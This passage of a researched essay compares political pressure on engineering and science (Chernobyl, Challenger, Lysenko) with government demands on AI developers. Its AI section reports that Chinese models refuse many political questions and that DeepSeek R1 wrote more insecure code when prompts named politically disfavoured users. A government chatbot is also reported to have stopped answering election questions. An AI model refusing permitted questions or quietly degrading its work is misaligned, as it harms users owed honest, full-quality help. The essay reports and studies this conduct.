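The demand for electricity also shaped the reactor. A government decree of 1966 planned 11.9 gigawatts of nuclear power by 1977, two thirds of it from RBMKs. When planners compared three reactor types for Chernobyl, the RBMK ranked worst on engineering and economic grounds. The ministries first chose a gas-cooled reactor, then changed their minds in 1969 because RBMK equipment was easier to get. The designers wrote that rapid automatic shutdowns were unacceptable at plants that supplied a large share of a region's electricity, so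 they built the system to reduce power gradually in most emergencies.

Soviet regulations should have exposed this, because they required designers to list every departure from the safety standards and get the regulator's approval. The documents for Chernobyl's third and fourth reactors listed none, although Shteynberg's commission later found many. Because there were officially no departures, nobody had to compensate for them. Until 1984 the regulator belonged to the same ministry as the reactor's designers.

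That ministry had also built the Soviet nuclear arsenal, and its prestige probably made its assurances hard to challenge. The bomb project had helped protect physicists from ideologists in 1949, but it also left behind institutes that few outsiders could question. One of the reactor's scientists later blamed the military reactors' long accident-free record for the belief that correct instructions were enough to guarantee safety. The designers relied on operators to follow instructions, but the instructions did not explain the danger.

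Secrecy continued after the explosion. By early June 1986 the government's investigators had reports of design defects, but the papers that Soviet experts presented in Vienna that August left them out. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the official position was that only flagrant violations of the rules by the staff could have caused the accident. The IAEA's group largely accepted this in 1986, but in 1992 it shifted much of the blame to the design. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, who went to prison for his part in the accident, argued in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (1995) that it had not shifted enough. He had an obvious interest in blaming the reactor, but the letters of 1983 and 1984 independently document the rod flaw.

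### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, three months before Chernobyl, killing all seven astronauts. The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in sections, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. When a booster ignited, the pressure opened the joint slightly, and the rubber had to spring into the gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is harder and springs back more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

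The forecast for Challenger's launch was 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier flight, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had got past the main seal. According to testimony collected by the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F in a conference call with NASA the evening before. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation, though he would not launch against the company's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a flight, after 24 successful ones, and that the rule might mean waiting until April.

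Thiokol's staff left the call to talk among themselves. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager there, then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund and Mason, decided to recommend the launch.

NASA's managers could point out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C), and that the O-rings had worked at 30°F (−1°C) in a test rig. Boisjoly admitted that he could not put a number on the risk, but he had seen much more soot, and much blacker soot, after the cold flight. With such mixed evidence, the decision depended on which side had to prove its case. Normally Thiokol had to show that a flight was safe, but Lund testified that on that evening the engineers had to prove that it was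 not. He said, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

The 24 successful flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If each flight had a one in fifty chance of disaster, all 24 would still succeed about 62% of the time. They had also all launched in warmer weather than this flight.

The warning also never reached the two officials who had the final say, because Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, decided not to tell them. Nor did they know that NASA had formally restricted launches because of the O-rings in July 1985, or that Mulloy had waived the restriction for six flights in a row. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this kind of failure "structural secrecy", as NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) explains. Information gets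 lost between the layers of an organization without anyone having to classify it.

The joint's history resembles that of the RBMK's rods. The Presidential Commission found that managers at NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognize the flaw, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. The managers were under pressure to fly more often. In 1985 NASA projected 24 flights a year by 1990, but the commission found that that year's nine flights had already strained the system.

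The American investigation moved faster than the Soviet one. Four Thiokol engineers testified within a month of the accident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. The American commission published its findings in June 1986, while Shteynberg's did not report until 1991.

### How much does doctrine explain?

| | Palchinsky, 1928–29 | RBMK, 1975–86 | Challenger, 1986 |
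|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Strong: the party treated its targets as beyond criticism and older specialists as class enemies | Weak | None |
| Schedule | Strong: rapid industrialization | Strong: electricity targets and available equipment | Strong: 24 flights a year |
| Secrecy | The police shot him in secret | Strong after 1975, weaker after 1983 | Managers did not pass the warning up |
| Standing of the design institutes | Slight: party leaders decided | Strong: the designers vouched for their own reactor | Moderate: NASA's experts could overawe a contractor |

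Doctrine mattered most in Palchinsky's case, where it mainly affected his punishment. Non-Marxist governments have also built wasteful dams and canals over engineers' objections. In another country, he would probably still have been overruled, but not executed.

Doctrine explains little about the RBMK. Nobody had banned the physics of boiling water or called it bourgeois, and the institutes' letters described the flaw in ordinary technical terms. Marxism may have contributed indirectly, since state ownership left no private insurer or independent owner to ask questions. But Marxism did not require the government to put the regulator in the same ministry as the designers. NASA, in a democracy, also judged the safety of its own launches. The loyalty-competence trade-off explains little here either, because the people who overruled the warnings were mostly able engineers.

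Schedule pressure is the only one of the four factors that was strong in all three cases. That does not prove it was the main cause, because all three cases were failures. Nearly every large project has a schedule, and many managers delay the work when an engineer objects. To measure the effect of schedule pressure, we would also need to count the warnings that managers heeded, but successful projects seldom have a commission to record them.

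NASA heeded a warning the day before the disaster and called off the launch because of high crosswinds. It had a written limit for wind but none for the temperature of the joints, so the engineers had to argue for one that night. The RBMK's operating rules also set no minimum power until after the Chernobyl accident, when the limit became 700 megawatts. But a written limit helps only if managers have to follow it. On the night the engineers argued for a temperature limit, the weather at sea was outside NASA's limits for recovering the boosters, and the manager in charge went ahead because those limits were only advisory.

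## What ended Lysenko's power, and why did it take until 1965?

Lysenko lost his power because the party removed his last patron, Nikita Khrushchev, in October 1964. Soviet scientists had given the leadership a convincing case against him in 1955. He had survived an earlier change of ruler, when Stalin died in 1953, but by 1964 geneticists had regained laboratories and found powerful allies among the nuclear physicists, so Khrushchev's successors had people ready to take Lysenko's place.

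### From Stalin to Khrushchev

Before he died, Stalin had begun to allow criticism of Lysenko, whose failures officials were reporting to him. In 1951 the party expelled Prezent on serious political charges, and he lost all his posts. In 1952 the *Botanical Journal*, with Stalin's permission, printed an article by Nikolai Turbin against Lysenko's claim that one species can turn into another. Turbin was an unlikely critic because he had gained from the 1948 ban, taking over the genetics department at Leningrad State University from the dismissed Mikhail Lobashev.

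Borinskaya and colleagues read these events as signs that Lysenko would soon fall. They also repeat Stalin's alleged remark that Lysenko "should be forced to love criticism". The remark would also fit what Stalin said in May 1948, when he wanted Lysenko under control but not destroyed. Stalin died on 5 March 1953, so nobody can know how far he would have gone.

Lysenko won over Khrushchev as he had won over Stalin, by promising much larger harvests. Khrushchev had run Ukraine for most of the 1940s, which probably also helped. According to the Russian news site Ukraina.ru, Khrushchev saw Lysenko as a true Ukrainian genius from a peasant background.

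Khrushchev allowed more argument than Stalin had. In 1954 the party's journal *Kommunist* called for free discussion in science and an end to dogmatism in biology. With the Central Committee's approval, several biological journals opened a debate on Lysenko's theory of species. Scientists and farm workers, who knew how poorly his methods performed, sent the authorities many critical letters. At Leningrad State University two defenders of genetics, Armen Takhtadzhian and Kirill Zavadskii, ran the biology faculty from 1953 to 1955, and biologists who had lost their jobs in 1948 came back.

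### The letter of 1955

The private letters brought no response, so the cytologist V. Ya. Aleksandrov, the botanist D. V. Lebedev and the geneticist Yu. M. Olenov decided to write one that many people would sign. On 11 October 1955 they sent a 21-page memorandum to the Presidium of the Central Committee, as the Politburo was then called, demanding an end to Lysenko's domination of biology. More than 300 scientists signed it.

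The signatures of the physicists and mathematicians carried the most weight. They included Landau, Tamm, Kapitsa and Sakharov, as well as Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, who were leading the work on nuclear weapons, and Mstislav Keldysh, a leader of the space programme. These scientists could argue that Lysenko's monopoly was harming Soviet defence as well as biology, and the leadership could not easily do without them.

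They also had a new reason to think Lysenko wrong, one they could judge without relying on biologists. In 1953 Watson and Crick showed that DNA consists of two strands joined by pairs of chemical units called bases. Each base pairs with only one of the other three, so the sequence on one strand determines the sequence on the other. A cell can copy the molecule by separating the strands and building a new partner for each. A mutation is a change in the sequence, which the cell then copies too. Lysenko had told the 1948 session that belief in a special substance of heredity was reactionary and idealistic, but physicists could now see what that substance was and how it worked.

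Signing was still risky. Khrushchev did not denounce Stalin's crimes to the party until February 1956, four months after the letter, which he reportedly called "outrageous". Vsevolod Stoletov, who had replaced a defender of genetics at the Timiriazev Academy in 1948 and was now a deputy minister, advised Khrushchev to hold a broad discussion, which Stoletov expected the official doctrine to win. But without the advance arrangements that had secured the result in 1948, the discussion brought the letter more support and left Lysenko almost isolated among scientists.

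Lysenko resigned as president of VASKhNIL in 1956, and some of his supporters also lost their posts because of the letter. Scientists wrote another letter that April, the *Letter to the presidium of the Communist party central Committee* (1956), which objected to his followers' contempt for physical and mathematical methods in biology.

But Lysenko kept the Institute of Genetics and became Khrushchev's personal adviser on agriculture, and it was still unsafe to criticize Lysenko. On 6 September 1958, the American magazine Science News ran the headline *Soviet Scientists Revert to Lysenko's Genetics*. In 1961, after defeating his rivals in the leadership, Khrushchev made Lysenko president of VASKhNIL again.

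### Genetics in the physics institutes

From 1956, geneticists found shelter in the physics institutes, which needed them. Radiation causes mutations, and in fruit flies the number of new mutations rises in proportion to the dose. Setting a safe limit for reactor workers requires an estimate of how many mutations a given dose causes. Lysenko's doctrine could not provide that estimate because it did not recognize genes, whose changes scientists could count.

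The historian Hiroshi Ichikawa, in *Protiv gegemonii lysenkoistov* ("Against the Lysenkoites' Hegemony"), finds that the military importance of radiation biology was the main argument for bringing genetics back. As the nuclear programme grew, the Academy of Sciences' presidium began to discuss the effects of radiation on living things regularly.

In 1958 Kurchatov's Institute of Atomic Energy began to set up a radiobiology department, with strong support from Yefim Slavsky, the minister responsible for the nuclear industry. One of the department's laboratories went to Sos Alikhanian, who had defended genetics at the 1948 session and then recanted. He could now study the genetics of microbes in an institute that Lysenko did not control.

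The new Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk had a different kind of protection. Ichikawa asks why it could open and grow while Lysenko was recovering his influence, and his earlier Japanese article points to the Academy's Siberian branch, which ran the institute and had considerable independence from Moscow. Lysenko's supporters tried to obstruct the institute. Science First Hand's *The Weissmanist–Morganist Stronghold in Siberia*, a memoir by a biologist who arrived from Moscow in May 1958, calls its founding "a daring challenge" to the country's top officials. The writer is proud of having been there, but the description seems fair because Khrushchev was openly supporting Lysenko.

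This shelter covered only research, and mostly research that someone could connect with radiation or defence. Lysenko's followers still controlled the agricultural colleges, so a future farm agronomist gained little from a genetics laboratory in an atomic institute.

### 1964 and 1965

Between 1962 and 1964 the Academy of Sciences reviewed Lysenko's work, but the government backed Michurinism again in a new decree. In the summer of 1964, while the Academy was electing new members, Sakharov spoke against Lysenko's domination of biology at its general meeting. In *Andrei Sakharov's Return*, Zhores Medvedev writes that the short but strong speech led the Academy toward a conflict with Khrushchev's government and brought threats of severe reprimands. Sakharov was much harder to punish than a biologist because he had helped to build the hydrogen bomb.

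The Central Committee removed Khrushchev in October, mainly for reasons unrelated to biology, before he could carry out the threats. Inspectors examined Lysenko's farm near Moscow in 1965, and he lost the directorship of the Institute of Genetics that year. He kept working at a laboratory on the farm.

Lysenko fell within a few months of Khrushchev, his patron, losing power. By then, twelve years had passed since Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA, and nearly ten since the letter. The Academy's review and the 1965 inspection both examined Lysenko's work, but the review had little effect while Khrushchev was in power, and by the time of the inspection nobody at the top had a reason to ignore it.

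Evidence alone was not enough to end Lysenko's power because he never needed to persuade biologists. He needed the support of one person, first Stalin and then Khrushchev, and neither had to accept the majority's opinion. To abandon Lysenko, Khrushchev would also have had to admit his own mistake, like the officials who had ordered vernalization. He could reverse any concession he made to biologists, as he did in 1961.

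But the scientists' efforts affected what happened when the Soviet leader changed. When Stalin died in 1953, geneticists had almost no institutions, and there were few organized critics to contradict Lysenko's promises to the new ruler. By the time Khrushchev fell in 1964, they had working laboratories and a textbook, and the Academy openly opposed Lysenko. The Soviet Union had also had to buy grain abroad after the bad harvest of 1963, which made it harder for anyone to promise Khrushchev's successors miraculous harvests.

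### A defeat that nobody could discuss

The new leaders restored genetics but did not allow an open account of what had happened to it. Many of Lysenko's followers had kept their posts, and senior party officials had supported him. Borinskaya and colleagues describe a tacit ban on criticizing him that lasted until the mid-1980s. The secrecy misled foreigners too. *Genetics*, *Time*'s article about Lysenko's "final defeat", said he had sent Vavilov to die in Siberia, but Vavilov had died in Saratov, on the Volga.

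Medvedev, a radiation biologist, wrote a history of the affair that circulated in unofficial copies because the authorities had banned its publication. *Lysenkoites raise their heads* (1969), published that February in the underground bulletin *A Chronicle of Current Events*, reported how he had lost his job. An order turned laboratories with fewer than four workers into groups, and his superiors applied it to Medvedev's laboratory even though it had seven. This abolished his post as laboratory head, which he had won in a competition, and they made him an "acting" senior research officer. Because he had not competed for the new post, they could then dismiss him as unfit for it.

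According to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*, after his book came out in English, the authorities confined him in a psychiatric hospital and later exiled him while he was on a research visit to London. They treated Valery Soyfer, Mark Popovsky and Raissa Berg, who also tried to record the events, similarly.

The ban ended in stages. *Pravda* first printed the scientists' 1955 letter, with some cuts, on 13 January 1989. On 16 October 1990 the state made a group of geneticists Heroes of Socialist Labour, according to the science portal Scientific Russia.

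### Countries under Soviet influence

Other communist states gave up Lysenko's doctrine at different times. The table follows Borinskaya and colleagues and, for the later Hungarian dates, *The presence and perception of Lysenkoism and Michurinist biology* (Szabó, 2014), a master's thesis based on the archives of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences. The East German entry relies on neither source, since Hans Stubbe's part there is well known.

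| Country | When the doctrine lost its hold | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| East Germany | It hardly took hold | A geneticist, Stubbe, headed the agricultural academy |
| Hungary | 1953–54, partly restored in 1958, abandoned in 1965–66 | A genetics institute survived throughout |
| Poland | After 1956 | The authorities had imposed it by administrative order |
| Czechoslovakia | Late 1950s | Most biologists rejected it, but Vladimír Novák defended it all his life |
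| China | 1956, officially | Geneticists soon suffered again, along with other scientists |
| Romania | Mid-1960s | It lasted about as long as in the Soviet Union |

Most of these dates follow events in Moscow: Stalin's death, Khrushchev's speech against him and Khrushchev's fall. So biologists in the other countries, like those in the Soviet Union, were generally waiting for a political signal. But some of their governments had enforced the doctrine more strictly than others, which affected how much damage there was to repair.

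Stubbe headed East Germany's agricultural academy, a position like Lysenko's in the Soviet Union. In the early 1950s he repeated the grafting experiments on tomatoes and found that hereditary traits did not pass between the grafted plants. Lysenko could have used his position to suppress such a result, but Stubbe had obtained it himself. Almost the only East German researcher who tried to prove the inheritance of acquired characteristics was Georg Schneider, who worked on axolotls, a kind of salamander. Until 1961 East German scientists could also cross fairly easily to West Berlin, so banning genetics would probably have driven geneticists to the West.

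Hungary had a weaker version of the Soviet system. Under the research plans of about 1950, biologists had to follow Michurinist methods, and the Genetic Institute in Budapest had to study grafting. Its director, the geneticist Barna Győrffy, kept his post. In November 1953 a scientist said at a committee meeting that setting genetics aside was doing great damage. The following year the institute was transferred to another section of the Hungarian Academy, which allowed it to return to basic research.

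At a meeting on 1 June 1956 Győrffy attacked what he called "citatology", the habit of settling scientific questions by quoting authorities. He said it had cost the economy more than genetics supposedly had, citing attempts to grow lemons and cotton in Hungary. The chairman closed the meeting by declaring the scientists free of dogmatism. But another speaker, Andor Bálint, said no administrative body had been able to influence the institute's work in those years. Szabó notes the contradiction. Both men may have been partly right if the institute did the required grafting and otherwise carried on with its own research.

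The freedom did not last. Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising that autumn, and at a second debate in October 1958 geneticists could ask for no more than coexistence. Lysenko spoke to a full house at the Hungarian Academy on 25 January 1960. He had received more than two hundred questions in advance and told the audience he had prepared all night and was still trembling. Sándor Igali, a scientist of that period, later wrote that people listened "in awkward embarrassment". They had heard it all before, and most could by then compare it with foreign genetics. Even so, genetics did not fully return to Hungary until Lysenko lost power in Moscow.

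China reversed its policy on genetics in 1956, when Mao invited "a hundred schools of thought" to contend. This was eight years before the Soviet change, and the Chinese party did not have to remove its leader first. The reversal gave geneticists little security because it depended on the same leader's permission. In 1957 the party turned against people who had accepted the invitation to criticize.

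Japanese specialists discussed Lysenko seriously until the mid-1950s, even though no government there enforced his doctrine. Borinskaya and colleagues attribute this to anti-American feeling after the war, the weakness of Japanese genetics, the hope of better harvests and poor information about the 1948 session. But Japanese geneticists could publish objections without losing their jobs, and his ideas dwindled to a marginal literature without anyone having to fall from power.

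### The revival in Russia

In 2014 two Russian books tried to restore Lysenko's reputation. Kononkov's *Two Worlds, Two Ideologies*, whose title recalls Lysenko's 1948 report, credits Lysenko with saving the country from famine. In *The Unknown Lysenko*, Zhivotovsky presents him as a founder of Soviet research on plant development and a pioneer of epigenetics, and writes that the geneticists "themselves contributed to what happened" in 1948.

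A third defender, the Moscow entomologist Anatolii Shatalkin, calls the 1948 session a destructive pogrom but blames it on party ideologists, British and American scientists and the US State Department, which he accuses of setting the two sides against each other. This is hard to believe, since Stalin had edited Lysenko's speech himself.

Geneticists and historians answered the revival of Lysenkoism with many critical publications. Open Access Government's *Mendel, Darwin and Lysenko* (2022) calls the appeal to epigenetics untenable and quotes a 2017 paper by Kolchinsky and colleagues, who found the revival "largely based on political arguments". The revival's supporters accuse genetics of serving American imperialism. The scientific reply is sound, but it can do little about a movement mostly concerned with national pride.

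Borinskaya and colleagues connect the revival with nostalgia for Stalin. Russians have put up more than 100 new statues of him since the 2000s. They also note that the defenders all learned biology from textbooks by Lysenko's followers and began their careers in institutes those followers controlled. If this is right, the decision to leave Lysenko's supporters in their posts after 1964 still had effects fifty years later.

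Some of Lysenko's defenders have attacked Vavilov, at a time when officials were trying to take over the main building and experimental farms of his old institute. The institute kept the building. *Literaturnaia gazeta*, a literary weekly, has printed articles in Lysenko's favour, while *Rossiiskaia gazeta*, the government's newspaper, has printed critical replies. The present campaign differs greatly from that of 1948 because Russian geneticists can answer it in print and still teach their subject.

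The Ukraina.ru article, written to mark fifty years since Lysenko's death, is more moderate than these books. It calls him a cult figure among Stalinists and blames him for turning a scientific dispute into a political one. But its editors added a note claiming that biologists now generally accept Lysenko as "also a geneticist". They also write that Vavilov failed because he did basic research when the country needed quick results.

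But Lukianenko's Bezostaya-1 drew on Vavilov's collection. According to the same article, Lysenko's team produced its own wheat varieties in two and a half years by skipping the official trials. Only one reached farms, on a small scale in Ukraine, and it had to go through the trials later.

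## What political demands do governments now make of AI developers and evaluators?

Governments tell AI developers what their models may say, choose which risks official evaluators study, and penalize firms that refuse their terms. China has the tightest controls on what models say. In the best-documented penalty, the US Pentagon banned its contractors from using the AI company Anthropic's products in military work after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on their use.

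There is no public evidence that any of these governments has made an evaluator change a safety finding. This is only mildly reassuring, because officials who altered a report would try to hide it. Historians first read Stalin's corrections to Lysenko's speech more than forty years after he made them. A government can also keep a danger out of the record by not funding research on it.

### China's content rules

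A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, learns to write from a huge collection of text. Its developer then trains it further, and can teach it to refuse some questions or answer them in a particular way.

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values", the party's official list of national virtues. They forbid content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. They also forbid content that many other governments restrict, such as terrorist propaganda. The stated aims are to protect national security and the public interest while the technology develops. The measures apply only to services for the public in China, so a laboratory can still build an uncensored model for its own research.

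In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee set numerical requirements for this duty, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has used the same approach since November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, eight of them related to core socialist values. Each provider must keep banks of test questions and pass three tests.

| Test | Questions drawn | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
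| Acceptable answers across all 31 risks | At least 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The third test stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses anything close to politics. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and a model may refuse no more than 15 out of 300. So the developer has to train the model to give acceptable answers on these subjects, as well as when to refuse.

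The document calls all of this "security". An answer that harms the country's image and one that encourages violence both count as failures in the same score. Because the pass mark applies to the average, a model could pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, whichever risks they concerned. A pass is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous a model is. Chinese officials would probably not see this as a flaw, since they consider political stability part of national security.

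Critics call the rules censorship and object that they also affect users abroad, because developers in other countries build products on Chinese models. Nobody has reported a case in which Chinese officials made an evaluator change a finding about a technical danger. Outsiders would be unlikely to learn of one, because officials and providers do most of the testing in private.

### How often do Chinese models refuse?

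In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, many times each. DeepSeek's model refused to answer about 36% of the time and Baidu's Ernie Bot about 32%, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused less than 3% of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers and made more factual errors.

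Developers seem to have intervened deliberately, although some of this behavior may come from training on Chinese internet text that censors had already filtered. Gaps in that text would more naturally produce ignorance or the official version of events than a refusal, which developers usually have to train. Pan and Xu also found that the difference between Chinese and American models was larger than the difference between asking in Chinese and asking in English.

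Promptfoo, an American company that tests AI products, reported a much higher refusal rate in January 2025, with DeepSeek's R1 model refusing about 85% of its 1,360 prompts. Promptfoo had written the prompts around subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, so the figure measures how thoroughly R1 avoids those subjects, not how often an ordinary user would get a refusal. Pan and Xu's 36% has the same limitation, though their questions focused less on forbidden topics.

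### Does political training make a model worse at technical work?

CrowdStrike, an American security company, published the most direct test in November 2025. It gave R1 and several other models 50 programming tasks that a careless programmer could easily solve insecurely. It then added details that should not have affected the code, such as who the program was for or where they were. Each model received 30,250 requests, made up of five attempts at each of 121 versions of every task.

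When CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek's R1 prompts with no politically sensitive details, about 19% of the programs R1 wrote had a security flaw. The share rose to about 27% when CrowdStrike told R1 that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused about 45% of requests for programs meant for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, in many cases after working out a full plan for the program. CrowdStrike ran its own copy of the model, so a filter on DeepSeek's website cannot explain the result.

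CrowdStrike suggested that training R1 to follow the party line may have taught it to associate certain words with bad behaviour, and that this carried over into the code it writes. It did not claim that DeepSeek intended to sabotage anyone's software. The explanation is plausible but untested, because outsiders cannot retrain R1 without the political material and compare the two versions. CrowdStrike also designed the test itself and sells protection against insecure software, so the result needs to be replicated independently.

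If the result holds up, content rules can make software less safe without anyone changing a safety report. The Chinese pass marks would not catch this, because they measure whether a model's answers are acceptable, not whether the code it writes is secure. There seems to be no comparable test of models that developers have adjusted to suit the American government.

### American rules on "woke" AI

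On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model gives accurate answers and admits uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" means developers do not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers. Unlike the Chinese measures, the order covers only what the government buys, and it says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

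The order's stated reason is that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes had made models inaccurate. It mentions a model that changed the race or sex of Vikings, popes and America's founders in pictures. This was a real failure of historical accuracy, and people of any politics could object to it. Trump used less neutral language at the signing, where he said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

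Critics at Brookings, a Washington think tank, see the order as a reversal of President Biden's policy, which had warned that carelessly used AI reproduces existing inequities and had called for safeguards against discrimination. The order's text gives them another argument, since it names DEI as its only example of an ideological dogma and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that distort a model's output. How common these things are is partly a question for research, so a model that followed the truth-seeking principle would report the evidence, including the disputes. A cautious vendor might prefer that its model avoid the subject.

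*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025), a December memorandum from the White House budget office, tells agencies how to apply the order, mostly by collecting documents from vendors. Every vendor has to supply its acceptable use policy, a technical description of the model, guidance for users and a way for them to report biased answers. An agency can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might request one poem praising a Democratic president and another praising a Republican, to see whether the model writes both. Agencies should avoid asking for a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The memorandum is not binding for national security systems, and it expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

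A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. But Hickok (2026) criticizes the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving too little attention to existing contracts. Some critics think the rules impose a political view, while others think they provide almost no oversight. Both could be right, since a vague rule that officials rarely enforce still lets them act against a vendor they dislike.

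The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, then wrote the principles into a standard contract clause. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) traces three versions, from March, June and 28 September 2026. The final version dropped most of the political wording after industry criticism. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it removed the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and now requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to give accurate, objective answers. The government kept the right to test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend it at any time.

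The final clause reassured some commenters on the drafts, although Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'* that they still worried about how it would work in practice. Companies and lawyers had objected publicly and the agency had changed its text, which Soviet geneticists could not have expected after August 1948.

Since 19 October, contractors have also had to disclose whether they modified a model to satisfy a foreign government, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The requirement would apply to a vendor that uses a model adjusted to the Chinese standard and to one that changed its model to comply with European law.

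### A chatbot that stopped answering

The administration's own chatbot soon tested the truth-seeking principle. On 29 September 2026 Trump launched America.gov, which answers questions from official records using models from Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, reported that it contradicted Trump on the 2020 election, climate change and term limits, and then stopped answering some political questions. At first it gave the National Archives' electoral count, 306 votes to 232. According to TheWrap's *Trump’s New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election*, it began refusing the question while Trump was still speaking at the launch. It also stopped saying whether he had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

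*US Government's New AI Chatbot Pulls Back From Debunking Trump*, an AFP report published by NDTV, says it was unclear whether officials had changed the chatbot's settings. A White House official said only that the site would continue to be updated. Officials likely did make a change, because a chatbot seldom starts refusing a whole group of questions within hours on its own. But the change was partial, as the next day the chatbot still cited official price statistics to reject Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

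The order asks for historical accuracy, but the government's own chatbot first answered accurately when asked who won an election, then later refused to answer. The refusal contained no false statement, and an election result is not a safety finding.

### What official evaluators study

In 2023 the American and British governments each set up an AI safety institute to test advanced models before and after release. Both renamed their institutes in 2025.

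In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse and help with making chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle argued that the public needed protection from people who would use AI against them, and said that the institute's work would not fundamentally change. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, was concerned that the government had explicitly dropped the focus on bias. Some critics suspected that ministers wanted to please Washington, since Britain and the United States had both declined to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris a few days earlier.

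The American change was more political. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre was to make voluntary testing agreements with developers, study threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign models and oppose burdensome foreign regulation. In March 2025, the magazine *Wired* had reported that the institute's new agreement with outside researchers no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness and asked them to help reduce "ideological bias".

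In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government told CAISI's parent agency to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks, and told CAISI to examine whether Chinese models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. In September CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models echoed inaccurate or misleading party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The general finding is probably right, since Chinese rules push models towards the party's account and Pan and Xu found much the same. But the plan did not include a matching test of whether American models repeat American officials' misleading claims.

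Elected governments may reasonably decide what their institutes study, and a small institute cannot study everything. Testing for help with biological weapons, which both institutes kept, may well prevent more harm than testing for bias. But some problems may then go unnoticed. Suppose a model used to sort job applications rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. An institute told to look only at security could test that model and publish an accurate report that doesn't mention the bias.

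No public record shows that either government changed an institute's result on a model, or dismissed an evaluator because of such a result. Outsiders can tell when an institute drops a subject by comparing its old remit with its new one. But if an official asked an evaluator to soften a single sentence about a model, outsiders would probably never find out unless the evaluator complained.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

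Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Talks over its model, Claude, then broke down. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

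Anthropic's limit on weapons rested partly on a safety judgment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026 that current AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The limit on surveillance was about civil liberties. The Pentagon argued that the law already governs military operations and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations can go ahead.

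Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), a Romanian newspaper article that draws on Reuters and Al Jazeera, reports that Anthropic rejected the defence secretary Pete Hegseth's demand in February. On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that governments normally keep for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The label went further than ending the Pentagon's own purchases, because it let the Pentagon order other companies to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

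Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. The table draws mainly on Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
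| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
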